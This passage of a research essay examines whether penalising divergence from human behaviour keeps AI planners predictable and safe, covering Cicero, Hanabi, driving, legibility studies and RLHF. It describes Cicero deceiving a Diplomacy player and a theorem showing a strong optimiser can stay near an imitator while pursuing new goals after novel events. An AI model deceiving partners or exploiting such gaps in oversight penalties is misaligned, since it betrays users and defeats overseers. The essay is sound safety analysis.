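Cicero starts from an imitation model that predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. A version of piKL then adjusts these predictions for what each player stands to gain, and Cicero chooses its own orders in response. The language model writes messages that fit those orders and the orders Cicero is trying to get from the recipient. After each reply, Cicero updates its predictions and plans again. The anchor is what a person would do after that particular conversation, so a promise can shift it.

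Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The games tested the whole system, so the result doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution.

Cicero's developers described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke to. They argue this because its language model bases messages on the orders Cicero intends at the time. Cicero can still break a promise, because it can replan after making one.

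Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI deception* (2024) that Cicero deceived other players and did not merely change its mind. In one of their examples, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. The developers' description could still be accurate if honesty means only that most messages fit the sender's current orders. But if honesty means not giving a partner a false belief that the sender is about to exploit, the message to England was plainly dishonest.

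Staying close to human play offers little protection against betrayal, because betrayal is an ordinary part of Diplomacy. If people in some position attack their ally one time in twenty, a planner that always attacks has a divergence from human play of ln 20, about 3.0. At the weight Diplodocus uses after the opening turn, the penalty is 0.0003 of a point. Someone who wants a loyal partner has to put loyalty into the reward, forbid betrayal, or train the anchor on people who keep their word.

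### Hanabi: learning to be a good partner

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, the partners try to play the cards 1 to 5 in order in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A player can use one of eight shared tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank, and the pair can regain tokens, mostly by discarding cards. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

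Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so experienced players give them extra meaning. A hint about a card's colour might, by convention, also mean "play this card now". A partner who uses a different convention may play the wrong card.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced piKL3, a three-step method for Hanabi. The first step was to train a network to imitate human play, using about 235,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. The network matched 63.6% of human moves and averaged 19.7 points when paired with a copy of itself. The people in the training games averaged 15.9, but the network always played the move it rated most likely, which removes many occasional mistakes.

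Hu and colleagues first built a better model of people. They generated 250,000 games in which both players used penalised search, with each player's λ drawn from one of four ranges, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10 points. They then trained a new network on those games, with each player's range as an input, so that it could imitate players of different strengths. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

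Two copies of the new network averaged 21.8 points with λ centred on 10 and 22.7 with λ centred on 1. Hu and colleagues note that as λ gets smaller, the score keeps rising but the network predicts human moves less accurately. Jacob and colleagues had found that Hanabi search with a suitable penalty scored much higher than imitation and predicted human moves at least as accurately. As in chess, a planner can get stronger up to a point without becoming less human-like.

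In the second step, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a partner for this human model. With ordinary training, the partner may learn a bizarre action that happens to make the human model respond well but would confuse a real person. They therefore had the partner take the action with the highest Q(a) + λ ln τ(a), which is the penalised planner without its randomness term. They set λ to 0.1 points, so the partner chooses an action that people take once in 1,000 times only if it is worth about 0.7 points more than one they almost always take.

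The third step added search during the game, to catch disastrous moves in situations the trained partner had never encountered. λ was 2 points, so the search overrode the trained partner only for a large gain. But the search was anchored to the trained partner from step two, not to the human policy. The large λ therefore kept the program close to its own earlier policy, and human data affected the final move only through the first two steps.

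### Two trials with Hanabi players

For the first trial, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 players of all levels. Each played once with piKL3, once with a baseline program and once with a human expert who had over 500 hours of experience. The baseline was trained in the standard way, by reinforcement learning partnered with the plain imitation network, with no penalty. The partners could not talk beforehand, and the programs waited before moving so that their speed wouldn't give them away.

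| Players | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediates | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

The first row also includes two newcomers, and the margins are standard errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 is a better partner for strangers than human experts are. Its overall lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error if we treat the groups of games as independent, so the claim is plausible but not secure. But experts did much better with each other than with either program, probably because they share a few well-known sets of conventions. The training data came from a site where such players are less common.

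The difference between piKL3 and the baseline was well within the margin of error, so a second trial had experts alternate between the two for up to 20 games. Over about 110 games each, piKL3 averaged 22.2 points and the baseline 21.2. piKL3 reached a perfect 25 in 32% of its games, and the baseline did so in 23%. Neither difference meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 for the average and 0.058 for perfect games). The trial also couldn't show which of the three steps helped, because nobody tested them separately with people.

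Both programs did far worse with strangers than with simulated partners. The baseline averaged 23.2 points with the imitation network it trained against and 16.7 with the 56 people. For piKL3, the trained partner from step two averaged 23.0 to 23.3 with its human model, while the complete program averaged 17.2 with people. These drops of about six points are much larger than any measured difference between the two methods. Some of the drop reflects the mix of players, since both programs scored above 21 in the experts' trial, but scores with a simulated human are an unreliable guide to scores with strangers.

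Human data of some kind still seems very valuable. Hu and colleagues report that both programs in their study averaged about 23 points when paired with an imitation network, while most earlier programs trained without human data averaged around 16 with a similar one.

### Driving in human traffic

A self-driving car's strategy can be dangerous without being bizarre. A car trained among copies of itself can learn to pass very close to the others, because they all react the same way and predict the same behaviour. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested whether a penalty would prevent this.

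The simulated cars trained on nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which was recorded on real roads. Each car earned a reward of 1 for reaching the recorded driver's final position, and no reward for staying in lane, driving at a suitable speed or keeping a safe distance. Crashing or leaving the road removed a car from the scene. The anchor learned from just 30 minutes of driving. The training loss gave a weight of 0.94 to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and 0.06 to KL(τ‖π).

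The headline success rate of 93% comes from the 200 scenes used for training. The table gives results for 10,000 unseen scenes, first with copies of the program driving all the cars, then with the program driving one car among recorded human drivers.

| Program | Goals reached, with copies | Goals reached, with recorded people | Collisions, with copies | Collisions, with recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
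| Imitation only | 49.2% | 44.0% | 14.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 85.7% | 67.4% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 86.7% | 76.3% | 6.4% | 14.7% |

The two self-play programs looked almost equally good when driving among copies of themselves. When recorded people replaced the copies, the collision rate tripled without the penalty and roughly doubled with it. The penalty helped most where paths crossed. On the training scenes, unpenalised cars that had to cross at least one other path collided 40 to 65% of the time in recorded traffic. For penalised cars, the collision rate in recorded traffic was only about 5 to 8 percentage points higher than among copies.

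The penalised cars also drove more like people. On the training scenes, they were on average about 60% closer to the recorded drivers' positions than cars without the penalty. But on unseen scenes with recorded traffic, they left the road more often, in 9.3% of trials compared with 7.0%.

### Larger anchors and longer training

Later projects changed the anchor and the scale of training. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small anchor with a large imitation model that sees the whole scene, while each simulated car sees only what is within 50 metres. They penalised KL(π‖τ) and rewarded each car with the logarithm of the probability that the anchor assigned to its action. This reward equals minus the log loss of an overseer who forecasts with the anchor, so they were in effect training the cars to be easy to forecast from human habits.

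Their main measure was a realism score from a Waymo competition, which compares simulated speeds, interactions and road positions with real ones. It rose from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741, while the best imitation model scored 0.766. Displacement from the recorded drives fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres. A baseline that appears to be their version of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method scored only 0.716, with a displacement of 12.3 metres. So a small anchor didn't help much in this setting, although it did in the 2024 study.

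*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* again used small anchors, but trained for far longer and varied how much human driving the anchor learned from. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road. A collision was "at-fault" if the controlled car caused it.

| Recorded human traffic, unless stated | No penalty | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
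|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Scenes completed without error | 96.7% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds. But the car left the road more often, so the share of scenes it completed without error hardly changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the car hits in each case. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the penalised cars' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%, though they still did better than the alternatives.

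Collisions also seem to have become milder. The largest change of speed on impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The paper reports that the share of at-fault collisions above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury climbs, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The 23.3% needs checking because, together with the paper's other figures for the unpenalised cars, it implies a mean of at least 2.6 metres per second, but the paper gives 2.10.

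In this study, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored higher for realism than the penalised cars (0.755 against 0.725), but it caused more than twice as many collisions in recorded traffic (1.6%).

### Why the penalty cost so little

Much of what the penalty changed in these driving studies hardly affected the reward. In the 2026 study, cars took an average of 3.8 seconds to finish a scene without the penalty and 6.4 seconds with it. The penalty also reduced their error along the direction of travel, relative to the recorded driver, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. Apart from a small discount for delay, the reward for arriving is the same at any speed, so a car loses very little by slowing to a human pace. The same penalty would lower the reward more if, for example, a taxi company trained its program to lose reward for every second of driving.

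The penalty could reduce collisions by making the car drive more like a person, or by filling its training with more human-like traffic. In their 2024 study, Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained cars one at a time among recorded drivers, which separates the two effects because the surrounding traffic was human with or without the penalty. On unseen scenes, the penalty cut collisions with recorded drivers from 19.5% to 11.4% and left the share of goals reached about the same. In this test, therefore, making the car drive more like a person reduced collisions by itself.

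However, recorded traffic exaggerates that benefit. The recorded cars can't react, and they move as though the original driver were still in the controlled car's place. They therefore make room for a car that follows the original driver's path, but a car that arrives early or takes a different path may hit one that would have braked in real life. Counting only at-fault collisions removes only some of this bias.

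Copies do react, and the penalty also reduced collisions among them. The rate fell from 8.9% to 6.4% on unseen scenes in the 2024 study, and from 1.0% to 0.2% with 30 minutes of data in the 2026 study. Human habits such as leaving a gap and waiting at junctions are presumably safer whoever else is on the road. Neither study tested its cars among live human drivers.

Faults in the anchor also carry over to the trained policy. In the 2024 simulator, replaying the recorded drivers' actions sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time, because of errors in reconstructing those actions. Reinforcement learning corrected most of this, but the off-road rate rose as the penalty got heavier. In the 2026 study, the car had more collisions overall with an anchor trained on ten minutes of driving than with no anchor.

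## Can people forecast what such a system will do?

The chess, Go, Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving studies measured how well programs match people, beat them or cooperate with them. Researchers could test whether a human anchor helps an overseer by asking people to put probabilities on the next move of each of two planners of similar strength, one with the penalty and one without. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from psychology and robotics.

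People forecast other people reasonably well, even in unfamiliar games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched videos of people playing and predicted where each player should move. They assigned the actual moves about as much probability as a computer model of a novice player did.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average prediction was substantially more accurate for other people's choices than for generative AI's choices. Their predictions correlated with their own choices about as strongly in both cases, which suggests that they start from what they would do themselves whether they are predicting a person or an AI. If so, a system that chose as they do would be easier for them to forecast.

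This is probably the best support for the anchor, but it is indirect, because the AI systems weren't planners and the experiment didn't compare versions with and without a penalty. The accuracy result is also for the average of many people's predictions, where individual errors partly cancel, which doesn't happen with a lone overseer. And generative AI learns largely from human writing, so learning from people evidently doesn't make a system as easy to predict as a person.

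Tests of human-likeness don't show whether people can forecast what a system will do, because a judge who can't tell two players apart may be able to forecast both of them or neither. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), judges tried to tell human players from programs moving through a video game. Their median accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, for one program trained with extra rewards to shape its behaviour. Familiarity with the game made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. The paper suggests that this is because everyone knows what walking looks like, and that experience would probably matter more in the full game.

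### Motion that people expect and motion that reveals a goal

People might call a robot "predictable" because it moves as they expect or because its intentions are obvious. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates these two meanings. Motion is **predictable** if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is **legible** if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

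Moving as people expect can conflict with making the goal clear early, as when a robot reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. If you know which object it is reaching for, you expect its hand to go straight there. But if you don't know, you can't tell for most of a straight reach which object it is heading for. You can tell sooner if the hand swings wide of the other object, though you wouldn't have expected it to take that path.

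Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model both inferences with a cost C, which represents whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. An observer who knows the goal gives a path ξ a probability proportional to e^(−C(ξ)). For an observer who has seen the hand move from its start S to its current position Q, the probability of each possible goal G follows from Bayes' rule:

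$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\;\propto\;P(G)\,\frac{e^{-C(\xi_{S\to Q})}\int_{\xi_{Q\to G}} e^{-C(\xi_{Q\to G})}}{\int_{\xi_{S\to G}} e^{-C(\xi_{S\to G})}}$$

The fraction is the share of all the paths to G, weighted by probability, that begin the way this one did.

Suppose the objects are 10 cm apart, the hand starts 50 cm in front of the midpoint between them, and the robot wants the object on the right. The observer considers only the shortest way to finish each reach, and treats a path as e times less likely for every extra 5 cm. Halfway through a straight reach, the right-hand object is about 1 cm nearer than the other, so the observer gives it a probability of 55%. If the hand has swung out to 10 cm right of centre by then, the right-hand object is 3.7 cm nearer and its probability is 68%. But the whole path is 2.2 cm longer than the straight one, so an observer who knew the goal from the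 start would consider it about a third less likely.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online. They made videos of three characters, each reaching once in a straight line and once along a curve: a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person whose head was out of the frame. Some participants were told the goal, drew the path they expected, watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched their expectation. Others watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

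The curved reach was more legible. It averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the straight reach and the 2.5 that random guessing would score. The straight reach matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. Both differences were statistically significant, but each explained only about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

The average for expectations also doesn't show how results differed between the characters. For the dot, the straight reach clearly matched expectations better than the curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa report the same for the person, but they print a p-value of 0.28, which would not support the claim and may be a misprint. For HERB, the straight reach matched expectations no better than the curved one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and each imagined a different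 path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

A straight reach is natural for a person, but many people did not expect one from HERB, a robot that looked clumsy or differently built to them. A planner anchored to human reaches would have moved HERB in a human way and still surprised them, which is a problem for the argument that human-like behaviour is predictable.

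A second study found that a robot can make its goal clearer by departing a little from the expected path, but that a large departure makes people doubt they have understood the situation. Dragan and Srinivasa varied the limit on how far a dot's path could depart from the expected one and collected data from 297 people. People identified the goal sooner as the limit rose to 40, but raising it further brought no improvement. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of a path with a limit of 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw one with a limit of 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

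Predictable and legible motion may also help people working alongside a robot. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that planning motion for these properties improved performance on a physical task, and that people found the collaboration more fluent and trusted the robot more.

Predictability matters most to an overseer who is sure of the planner's goal, but one who suspects the goal is wrong needs the planner's actions to reveal it. A penalty for departing from common human behaviour doesn't make the goal clearer, and can obscure it, because the actions that would reveal the goal may be ones that people rarely take.

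### Penalising what surprises the observer

Explicable planning replaces the human policy with the observer's own expectations. What you expect from a machine may differ from what you would do in its place, and it may also be wrong. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, give the example of a drone flying in a strong wind that the observer doesn't know about. The observer expects it to fly almost straight to its destination. The best route in the wind is a wide curve, but a zigzag that stays near the straight line would look more normal. The method looks for a policy that maximises

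$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\xi)\parallel p^{H}(\xi)\big)$$

Here r is the designer's reward and γ is a discount on later rewards. A course of events, ξ, is a whole sequence of situations and actions. The agent produces each course with probability p(ξ), and the observer expects it with probability p^H(ξ). The penalty splits into two parts at every step:

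$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^{H}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\ln\frac{T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T^{H}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right]$$

The term with π and π^H is the familiar penalty, except that it uses the action the observer expects instead of the action people take. T gives the real probabilities of an action's results, and T^H gives the probabilities the observer believes. Unlike a penalty based only on a human policy, this one therefore also reduces the agent's reward for going where the results of its actions would surprise the observer, even if the actions themselves would not.

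The agent isn't given π^H or T^H, but it needs only the sum of their logarithms, u = ln T^H + ln π^H. Gong and Zhang estimate u by showing people pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and asking which is closer to what they expected. They assume that people choose a clip 73% of the time when its total u is 1 higher than the other's. The agent then maximises r + λu, plus λ times two measures of randomness, one for its own choices and one for its surroundings.

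The refund for random surroundings gives the agent no net gain from going where results are hard to foresee, as long as the observer knows how unpredictable those places are. Unpredictable results also lower u, and for such an observer this cancels the refund.

Gong and Zhang first tested the method in four simulated navigation tasks with artificial observers. In two of them, the observer wrongly believed that passing close to a pit made the agent more likely to fall in. An ordinary reinforcement learner took the shortest path, while the penalised agent made a detour round the pit. In the other two, the observer thought that the agent would slip on ice but cope well with sand, though it handled ice perfectly well. The penalised agent took the sandy route when sand only slowed it down, but crossed the ice, against the observer's expectations, when it could easily get stuck in sand. Its average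 reward was within 2 points of the ordinary learner's in three tasks and about 2 points higher in the fourth, on a scale where reaching the goal earned 100.

These paths are better evidence than the published "explicability" scores, which seem to include the reward as well as the divergence penalty. The method defines the score as a negative divergence, which can't be above zero, but most of the published scores are near 90 and closely follow the rewards.

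The human study simulated a car driving on a motorway in sleet when the car in front suddenly slowed down. Of the 14 people who trained the system, 12 expected braking to work well, although the road was slippery. An agent trained only on people's expectations braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The ordinary learner changed lanes immediately. The penalised agent braked first, as people expected, and then changed lanes.

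Another 11 people rated the three behaviours out of 10. The penalised agent averaged 7.6, the agent trained only on expectations 5.9 and the ordinary learner 5.0. The reported difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the test is meant for ratings from three separate groups, and here the same people rated all three behaviours. They rated what they preferred after seeing the whole manoeuvre and didn't have to predict what the car would do next, so the study doesn't show that the penalty made the car easier to forecast.

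### Penalising ambiguity about the goal

A designer can put legibility into the planner's values in much the same way. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, give the agent a model of an observer who watches its actions and tries to work out which of several policies it is following. The agent adjusts the value of each action to

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\alpha\ln P^{H}(\pi_R\mid a,s)$$

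where π_R is the policy that the agent is really following, and α sets how much reward it will give up to make this clear. By Bayes' rule, the added term equals ln P(a|π_R,s), minus the logarithm of the action's average probability across all the candidate policies, plus a constant. An action therefore gains value if it is typical of the agent's own policy, and loses value if it is also typical of the others.

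A legibility term, which rewards actions that reveal the agent's goal, can favour an action that a human-policy penalty discourages. Suppose that people pursuing the agent's goal take a common action 70% of the time and a distinctive one 30% of the time, while people pursuing a rival goal also take the common action 70% of the time but the distinctive one only 2% of the time. If an observer starts out undecided between the two goals, seeing the common action leaves the probability of the right goal at 50%, while seeing the distinctive action raises it to 94%. The legibility term, with weight α, therefore favours the distinctive action by 0.63α. The human-policy term, λ ln τ(a), rewards doing what people with the agent's goal usually do, and it favours the common action by 0.85λ.

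Persiani and Hellström tested the method on an agent that had to get through a tunnel while walking on cells of one colour as much as possible. With a larger α, the agent avoided other colours more strictly, because walking on them suggested a different policy.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility to the simulated observer | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle | 99% | 96% | 95% | 87% |

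By α = 1, most of the gain in legibility had been achieved, and the tunnel completion rate had fallen by four percentage points. But the observer was simulated and was programmed with every policy the agent might be following. A real overseer may never have considered the harmful policy, in which case no action will lead them to infer it.

In a test of a different method, a robot told participants some of its planned actions, and they guessed its goal. They guessed it much sooner if the robot began with the most informative actions than if it listed its plan in order or in reverse. These were usually the actions that directly brought about the goal. A robot that announces its plan this way doesn't have to change how it acts, but the overseer has to trust the announcement.

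### What a record of past behaviour can settle

An overseer may also be able to learn a system's habits by watching it for long enough. Bellot and colleagues showed with the medical example that this can fail when conditions change. They also work out when it succeeds, assuming that the system correctly predicts the results on record.

In that example, new patients take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. The record gives direct evidence only about past patients who had that blood pressure without the drug. The others might have responded in any way if their blood pressure had been different, and the system might believe any of those possibilities. The observer can therefore rule out a treatment only if it looks worse than the alternative even when all the unknown cases are assumed to favour that treatment.

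In the example, 40% of past patients had the relevant blood pressure. The record then limits the system's estimate of the first treatment's success rate to between 20% and 80%, and of the second's to between 40% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so the system could choose either treatment. Suppose instead that 90% of past patients had that blood pressure. If 70% of all patients given one treatment had that blood pressure and did well, that treatment's success rate must be at least 70%. If 50% of all patients given the other treatment had that blood pressure and did badly, the other treatment's success rate is at most 50%. The observer can then be sure that the system won't choose the other treatment.

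In this simple case, with no other information about the patient, the observer can rule something out only if the new condition held in more than half of past cases, averaged over the two treatments. An observer who watches a system in ordinary conditions therefore learns little about what it will do in rare ones. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching it in several relevant environments can narrow the ranges. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, however much past behaviour they have seen.

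The limits widen if the system's own estimates are slightly wrong, or if it pursues something that only correlates with the outcome the observer recorded. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to that outcome, the record is useless for this purpose.

A human anchor could help an observer forecast what the system will do in a new situation, where past behaviour can't. Suppose the system is a penalised planner and the observer knows that doctors in the new situation would choose the first treatment 90% of the time. Because success rates lie between 0 and 1, the penalty stops the planner from shifting the doctors' odds by more than a factor of e^(1/λ), whatever it believes. At λ = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, so the planner must choose the first treatment at least 55% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the planner could choose the first treatment with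 almost any probability. The anchor can therefore help only if the penalty is heavy and the observer has a reliable record of what people do in the new situation.

### Whose behaviour to use as the anchor

A human policy has to be built from records of people acting, which exist in huge numbers for some activities. But to model the overseer's expectations, a designer has to ask the overseer about the particular system, because people expect different things from different machines. Gong and Zhang had only 14 usable trainers for one driving manoeuvre. Dragan and Srinivasa's five informants disagreed about a single reaching motion, so a model fitted to one overseer may not suit another.

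The two targets are the same if the overseer expects the system to act like the people in the records, knows how those people act, and understands the situation as they do. This might hold for an experienced driver watching a car in normal traffic, but it is less likely for a beginner watching a program that imitates chess masters.

Suppose masters in some position sacrifice a piece 60% of the time and play a quiet move 40% of the time. A program that copies them exactly has zero divergence from the human policy. If a beginner predicting the program's move gives the sacrifice a probability of 2%, the beginner's average log loss is 2.36 nats, equivalent to giving the actual move a probability of about 9%. Someone who knew how masters play would have a loss of 0.67 nats. A heavier penalty on divergence can't help the beginner, because the divergence is already zero.

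If the program instead matched the beginner's expectations, the beginner's loss would fall to 0.10, but the program would win 51% of its games, compared with 68% when it copied the masters. Wrong expectations can also cause harm, as when the simulated car braked on sleet. A designer can lower λ so that the program makes exceptions when enough is at stake, but those exceptions will surprise the overseer.

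One compromise is to imitate people at the overseer's level, as a designer could do in chess with the Maia networks from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). That should make the program easier to predict for overseers who assume it plays as they do, but not for a club player who knows the program is strong and expects it to find better moves.

Both targets also change over time, as Go games from before and after AlphaGo suggest. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had played before.

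Overseers can also learn how the machine behaves, so that the machine has to change less. Dragan and Srinivasa report that, in preliminary tests, getting used to a robot's motion helped people predict it. This helped much less when the motion was unnatural, and they suggest that the robot may have to learn from people as well.

### What people want from an AI partner

Surveys commonly find that people want AI teammates to be predictable, especially when the AI acts with a lot of autonomy. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, note that few experiments have tested how predictability affects teams. In their own experiment, 116 people played a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs share a kitchen and both earn a reward for each dish they deliver.

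The AI chef had settings that encouraged or discouraged delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. Each participant played some rounds with settings they chose, some with fixed settings they could see, and some with settings hidden from them. After every round, they rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable their AI partner was on a 21-step scale.

Showing people the partner's fixed settings raised its predictability rating by 1.8 steps compared with hiding them, after adjusting for the score and other differences between rounds. Letting people choose the visible settings added almost nothing to that rating, but it made the partner seem more effective and enjoyable. People also rated the partner as more predictable when they thought it had followed its settings. Knowing what the partner was trying to do therefore seems to have mattered more for predictability than controlling it.

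However, these ratings may not measure how well people could forecast the partner. Rated predictability rose by 0.9 steps with each extra dish the team delivered, so two more dishes went with about the same increase as showing the settings. People may have called a partner predictable partly because the game had gone well.

People's choices are somewhat better evidence. They could choose their partner for the last round in each kitchen, and most chose the one they could control. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez read this as a preference for a partner whose next action is easier to guess, though people may just have liked a clear division of labour.

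## Does the constraint hold for strong optimisers in new situations?

In most of the chess, Diplomacy and driving tests, the planner faced situations much like those in its human records. A more capable system in wider use would often meet situations that no record covers, and it would be better at finding behaviour the penalty fails to prevent. Much of the evidence on whether the penalty still works under these conditions comes from language models, which developers have often trained with the same kind of penalty.

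### A text predictor as the anchor

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they also train a second network, the reward model, to score answers roughly as people would, and then train the language model to get high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is the penalised planner's objective with the reward model's score in place of Q.

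The anchor τ is often the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. The textbook explains that a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) adds that the penalty helps keep the text fluent and varied.

Training programs usually estimate the divergence from the tokens the model writes. If the model gave a token a probability of 50% and the anchor gave it 10%, that token adds ln 5, about 1.6 nats. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI trained InstructGPT with this estimate, which is right on average but can be negative for a single token. DeepSeek trained its mathematics model, DeepSeekMath, with a variant that has the same average but is never negative.

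A text predictor is a much less specific anchor than a policy cloned from experts. Each Maia network learned from chess players of similar strength who were all trying to win. A text predictor learns from a great many writers with different purposes, and it predicts their mistakes, insults and fiction along with their good advice. Staying close to it means writing a plausible continuation of a document, which may not be what a careful person would do. Fine-tuning on good answers narrows this gap, but the penalty still compares tokens, so a model that lays out a harmful plan in ordinary sentences may incur very little penalty.

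### What an uncertain imitator permits

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can fail even if the people in the record would never do anything dangerous. The penalty keeps the planner close to a model of those people, and the model's predictions of what they would do are guesses in situations the record doesn't cover.

Training an imitator makes KL(h‖τ) small, where h is the policy of the people being imitated. This direction of the divergence barely penalises the imitator for giving a small probability to things people never do. A planner then keeps KL(π‖τ) small. The overseer wants KL(π‖h) to be small, but this doesn't follow from the other two being small.

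KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns close to a third can't be far from each other. A planner can therefore be close to an imitator that is close to people, and still be far from people. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose people always choose tails, and the imitator gives heads a probability of 1%. KL(h‖τ), the divergence between people and the imitator, is then only 0.01. A planner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes chooses heads, which they never do. The example works however small the two permitted divergences are.

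Even if the imitator chooses heads only 1% of the time, a planner optimising for heads could choose it 36% of the time while staying within 1 nat of the imitator.

If an imitator has no data on what people do in some situation, it should spread its probability over the many actions it can't rule out. An optimiser constrained to stay close to the imitator can then take any of those actions for a modest penalty.

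### The theorem on new events

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every program that could have produced the record of human actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for more. As the record grows, programs that predict it badly lose weight. The imitator forecasts the next action by averaging the programs' predictions, using their current weights.

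An event here is anything that a program can recognise from the history so far, such as the first time that an action is likely to send an email to the White House. Let E be an event that has never happened before and is happening now. Let U be the utility function that the planner maximises, and let v be any value below the best it could expect. The theorem states that some policy has an expected utility above v and a divergence from the imitator, over all the remaining steps, of less than

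$$\frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\tau(x)\big)}{\log 2}$$

K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises something, x is the history so far, and τ(x) is the probability the imitator gave to that history. The small constant d covers the code for searching and a few logical steps. If the goal and the event are both simple, a nearly optimal policy can therefore be close to the imitator, whatever the people in the record were like.

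The proof takes any program that predicts people and builds a second version. The new version behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. Because E has never happened, both versions have made the same predictions, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. The second version loses weight only because it is longer. If it is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least about one millionth of the original's.

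The imitator therefore assigns a probability of about one in a million to people starting to maximise U as soon as E happens. A planner can behave this way with a total divergence from the imitator of about ln(1,000,000), or 14 nats. Most of the divergence comes at the start, because after a few of the new actions the imitator quickly gives the second version more weight and begins to predict more of the same.

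A fixed penalty has the same problem, because it penalises the new behaviour only once. With λ = 0.1, 14 nats are equivalent to 1.4 units of reward. A planner that gained an extra 0.01 per step from the new behaviour would make up for this after 140 steps. A quantiliser also has this problem if its cap applies to the imitator's probabilities.

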